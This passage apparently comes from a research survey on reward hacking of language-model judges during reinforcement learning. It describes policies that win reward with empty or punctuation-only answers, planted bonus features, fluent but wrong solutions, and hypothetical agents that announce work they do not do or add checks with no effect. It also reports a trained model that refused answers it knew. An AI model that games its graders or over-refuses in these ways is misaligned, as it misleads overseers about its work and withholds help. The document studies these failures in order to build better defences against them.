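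Zhao and colleagues then gave several judges ten responses with no content, some of them just a punctuation mark. On one set of general questions, the Qwen judge accepted these 51% of the time on average, GPT-4o 10%, and OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 less than 1%. Asking a judge to reason step by step or taking a majority of its verdicts didn't reliably help. Removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge only compared the response with the correct answer, helped considerably.

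They also trained a more robust judge by taking 20,000 solutions, cutting them off after the first sentence, labelling them wrong, and adding them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The new judge rejected nearly all the empty responses and still agreed closely with people on ordinary ones (kappa 0.90). But this test used a fixed list of responses, not a policy that could search for new ones.

Gupta and Joshi describe a later experiment that did train a policy against a judge. With an unrepaired judge, 5 of 10 training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. Training the judge on known tricks cut its false acceptances from an average of 655 per run to 42 and prevented every collapse. A new search still found inputs that the repaired judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

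Judges that reason before they decide have changed the problem but not removed it. In another study in the survey, policies exploited non-reasoning judges of every size. Policies trained against reasoning judges scored well with the stronger judge that the researchers used as a check, but they did so with outputs that misled it too.

### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows a response's true score or when hacking begins. CHERRL, the training environment that Wang and colleagues built around their formula, makes both visible by deliberately adding a bias. One judge scores each response against a rubric. A second judge checks for one feature, and responses with it get a bonus of 0.5. The policy, Qwen3-4B, receives only the total.

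They planted four biases in two kinds of task. The table gives the training step at which hacking began. They define this as the point where the total diverged from the rubric score and the feature became common among high-scoring responses.

| Feature that earns the bonus | Following instructions | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | never | 68 |
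| A particular layout | 301 | never |
| Praise for its own answer | 478 | 460 |

Hacking began earlier when the feature had appeared more often in good responses than in bad ones during the first 60 steps. Training reinforced such a feature along with the good work, so the policy received the bonus sooner. Once hacking had begun, it seemed to spread more slowly when the feature was harder to produce. The layout spread slowest, and Qwen3-4B produced it only 66% of the time when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

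All the hacked policies did worse on a separate test than a policy trained without the bonus, but some still beat the untrained model. On health questions, the untrained model scored 42.8 and training without the bonus raised this to 47.4. The hacked policies scored 44.4, 43.2 and 36.1. On instruction following, all three hacked policies scored below the untrained model.

The "true" score here also comes from a language model, so it may have its own biases, and each result comes from one small model. More encouragingly, an agent that read the training logs without knowing about the planted bias noticed the hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when the hacking began were off by only 20 steps on average.

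### Predicting the first exploit

A policy can only exploit a weakness that it stumbles on. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore measured two rates before training: how often the policy produces a certain kind of empty response ($p$), and how often the judge accepts it ($f$). They call the product exposure. With $N$ responses per training step:

$$\text{rewarded responses per step} = N \times p \times f$$

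With 256 responses per step, a trick that the policy uses in 4% of responses and the judge accepts 30% of the time is rewarded about three times per step. A trick that the policy uses in 0.3% of responses is rewarded only about 0.7 times per step, even if the judge accepts it 90% of the time.

The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced only 19 such responses in 174,760 without being taught to. Lyu and colleagues therefore taught it to produce 14 kinds of them at different rates before training it on maths problems against seven judges. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of 36 runs. The kind it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six and the highest production rate in only two. In six further runs with two kinds, exposure correctly predicted which kind the policy would exploit first and roughly when.

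The exploits appeared only on hard problems. If a judge accepts one response in a group of eight, that response gets an advantage of +2.65. If it accepts six, each gets only +0.58. An empty response that the judge wrongly accepts therefore gets a much larger advantage when the honest attempts fail.

Blocking a known trick delayed exploitation only briefly. In two runs, the researchers blocked the kind of trick the policy had exploited before, and the policy found another one 10 or 20 steps later than it had found the first. Exposure also predicts only the first exploit, and in several runs a different one later replaced it.

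None of the three runs without the preparatory teaching led to an exploit within 300 steps. This is reassuring, but a larger policy or longer training might find tricks outside the 14 kinds. Newer judges differ widely in how often they accept the empty responses. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted one of them on 85% of problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of them on at most 1.5%.

### How much a better judge helps

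Some researchers expect hacking to depend on how far the judge's ability exceeds the policy's, but it might depend on the judge's ability alone. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) compared these explanations using two small policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school maths problems. The judges read each problem and solution but weren't given the correct answer. The table shows the smaller policy's results before and after 150 training steps, on problems it hadn't trained on.

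| Judge | Solutions the judge accepts | Solutions that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

In 12 combinations of judge and policy, average accuracy never rose by more than four percentage points. To see whether the judges were responsible, Wang repeated the training but rewarded correct answers instead of using the judges' verdicts. The larger policy gained 5.4 points, so the judges had prevented a real improvement. The smaller one gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so even a perfect judge might not have improved it.

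Judges that were better at separating right from wrong solutions at the start later accepted fewer wrong ones (rank correlation −0.69). Within each family of models, the larger judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, because judges from three families varied widely even though all had 7 to 8 billion parameters.

It is less clear whether the ability gap explains how soon a policy fools its judge. In a comparison planned in advance, the policy further below its judge in ability fooled it 3.5 times sooner, the opposite of what the gap explanation predicts. But 12 combinations are too few to rule that explanation out, and only one judge was smaller than its policy.

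The solutions that fooled these judges were fluent but contained ordinary mistakes. One had three correct numbers, 5, 8 and 28, but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41. Run C could fool a judge in a similar way, because each of its steps looks sound and its fault is a missing step.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, report more favourable evidence, and from agents. People labelled 931 runs on phone tasks as successes or failures. Six judging methods, each tried with five models, matched those labels 76% to 91% of the time. The researchers then trained a phone agent with 7 billion parameters, using the app environment's own rule-based checker or one of three judges as the reward:

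| Source of reward | Agrees with people | Trained agent's success, easy tasks | All 116 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% |

More accurate rewards produced better agents. The rule-based checker had an advantage because it also graded the trained agents, but among the judges, the more accurate ones also produced better agents. Gupta and Joshi report a similar pattern from another study, in which judges with at most 81% accuracy made a policy worse and judges with at least 92% accuracy improved it.

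GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate but made different errors. When GPT-5.2 passed a run, it was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 80.2% for Qwen. This may explain why the agent trained with GPT-5.2 was slightly better, although the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training. But this precision made no difference to how well judges ranked agents across the 30 combinations of method and model. A developer who picks a judge by how well it ranks agents could therefore overlook the errors that do most harm in training.

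Wang and colleagues also examined 78 runs that at least four of five methods misjudged when using a Qwen model. Of these, 71 were failed runs that the judges had passed. The two most common causes, with 27 runs each, were that the agent violated a constraint or only partly completed the task. Run C on the larger account would belong to the second group.

### Which errors carry over to new tasks

A judge's error does less harm if it affects only the task where the judge made it. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, investigated this in 814 training runs. Their models, which had 7 to 8 billion parameters, answered short factual questions or said "I don't know". An answer earned a reward of 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned 0.5.

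Judges' mistakes about single answers mostly didn't carry over to new questions. On the training questions, judges accepted wrong answers from the models they had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points, because the models had memorised wrong answers to specific questions. Even training with a judge that knew the correct answers improved only about one in a hundred answers to new questions.

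The judge's errors did carry over to the model when they affected a whole kind of question. The researchers had made one judge strict so that the model would learn to abstain, and this judge doubted answers about the capitals of former states. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 12 questions of this kind among the 750 used in training, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, on questions outside the training set, the model refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known. It still knew most of them, since it correctly named 94% of the refused capitals when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".

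To confirm the cause, they set the verdicts on those 12 answers by hand and changed nothing else. With a fairly lenient grader, the model refused 5% of the former capitals when all 12 verdicts were correct and 90% when all 12 were wrong. With a stricter grader, four wrong verdicts raised refusals from 31% to 85%. The model also refused many answers that its judges would have accepted. Overall accuracy and the overall refusal rate didn't reveal the problem.

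The form of answers also carried over to new questions. In all eight runs, training against a grader that favoured long answers led to longer answers on those questions.

### Why a panel of judges may not help

A common remedy is to ask several judges and take the majority verdict. This reduces noise, and also bias if the judges have different biases, but it can't remove a bias they share.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges make the same mistakes when they choose the better of two answers. If $n$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar{\rho}$, the panel carries about as much statistical information as this number of independent judges:

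$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

The main panel had ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each. The correlation between judges was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. A majority vote of the three was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one judge, compared with about 98% if their errors had been independent.

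Adding five weaker open-weight judges to six frontier ones made the panel's errors more independent, raising the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but a panel of three frontier judges from different companies was still more accurate.

Low correlation between judges' votes can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues simulated a weakness in part of a panel by changing the correct labels on pairs where judges who strongly favoured one position chose the answer in the other. The votes then appeared more independent (their effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0), but the majority verdict became less reliable. A developer has to check the panel against trusted labels to notice the drop in reliability.

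Yue and Vance used the majority vote of five judges as the reward. The majority rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct answers about former capitals. The trained models refused to answer 85% and 95% of the questions in that category, so voting did not correct an error that the judges shared.

A panel of tactic judges would fail in the same way if every judge overlooked missing paging loops. But executing the code from the runs on an account with several pages would still reveal the missing loops.

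### What an agent could learn from tactic verdicts

These experiments rewarded correct or well-written responses, not tactics, so applying their results to verdicts about tactics is an inference. The table lists changes an agent could plausibly learn to make if the judge handled them badly.

| Reward | What the agent might learn | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Match with run A | Copy A's endpoint and variable names | None by itself, but the agent may abandon B's equally good endpoint |
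| Match with run A | Announce that it will read every page, then read one | Wrong totals on larger accounts |
| Match with run A | Include a check that looks like A's but has no effect | Errors that A's check would have caught |
| Rarity | Vary endpoints, loops or the order of independent steps | None |
| Rarity | Describe the usual procedure in new words | None |
| Rarity | Add needless lookups or retries | Slower runs, and possibly a repeated payment |

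A match reward could lead an agent to use one trick in every run, since the trick still gets the bonus however common it becomes. Under a rarity reward, a trick loses value as it spreads, so the agent is more likely to repeat one tactic while making it look different to the judge each time.

Exposure could help a developer guess which trick would appear first. Suppose 10% of an agent's runs stop after the first page, and the judge wrongly matches 20% of those with A. Suppose also that 1% of runs make an empty announcement, and the judge accepts 60% of those. With 256 runs per step, stopping early earns about five undeserved bonuses per step and the empty announcement about 1.5. Stopping early is therefore the more urgent problem, even though the judge catches a larger share of those runs.

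Conditional advantage gives some indication of how much harm would follow. An agent that copied A's names would often copy A's tactic too, so it might improve for a while and then level off. If it learned to announce work without doing it, it could get worse.

A judge's errors are most likely to carry over to new tasks when they depend on a recognisable feature. For example, an agent trained against a judge that always rejected B's endpoint could learn to avoid that endpoint on every task, perhaps from only a few examples. If the judge wrongly matched one unusual run on one task, the agent might repeat that run only on that task.

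During training, a more reliable check, such as executing the code, could replace the judge in some steps. Egashira and colleagues tried the equivalent for arithmetic, replacing a faulty checking program with an accurate one in some steps. One step in ten was enough when the faulty program alone would only have stalled progress, but preventing a collapse took every second step. In most cases the model kept the trick and combined it with correct work, so an agent might learn to read every page and still copy A's variable names.
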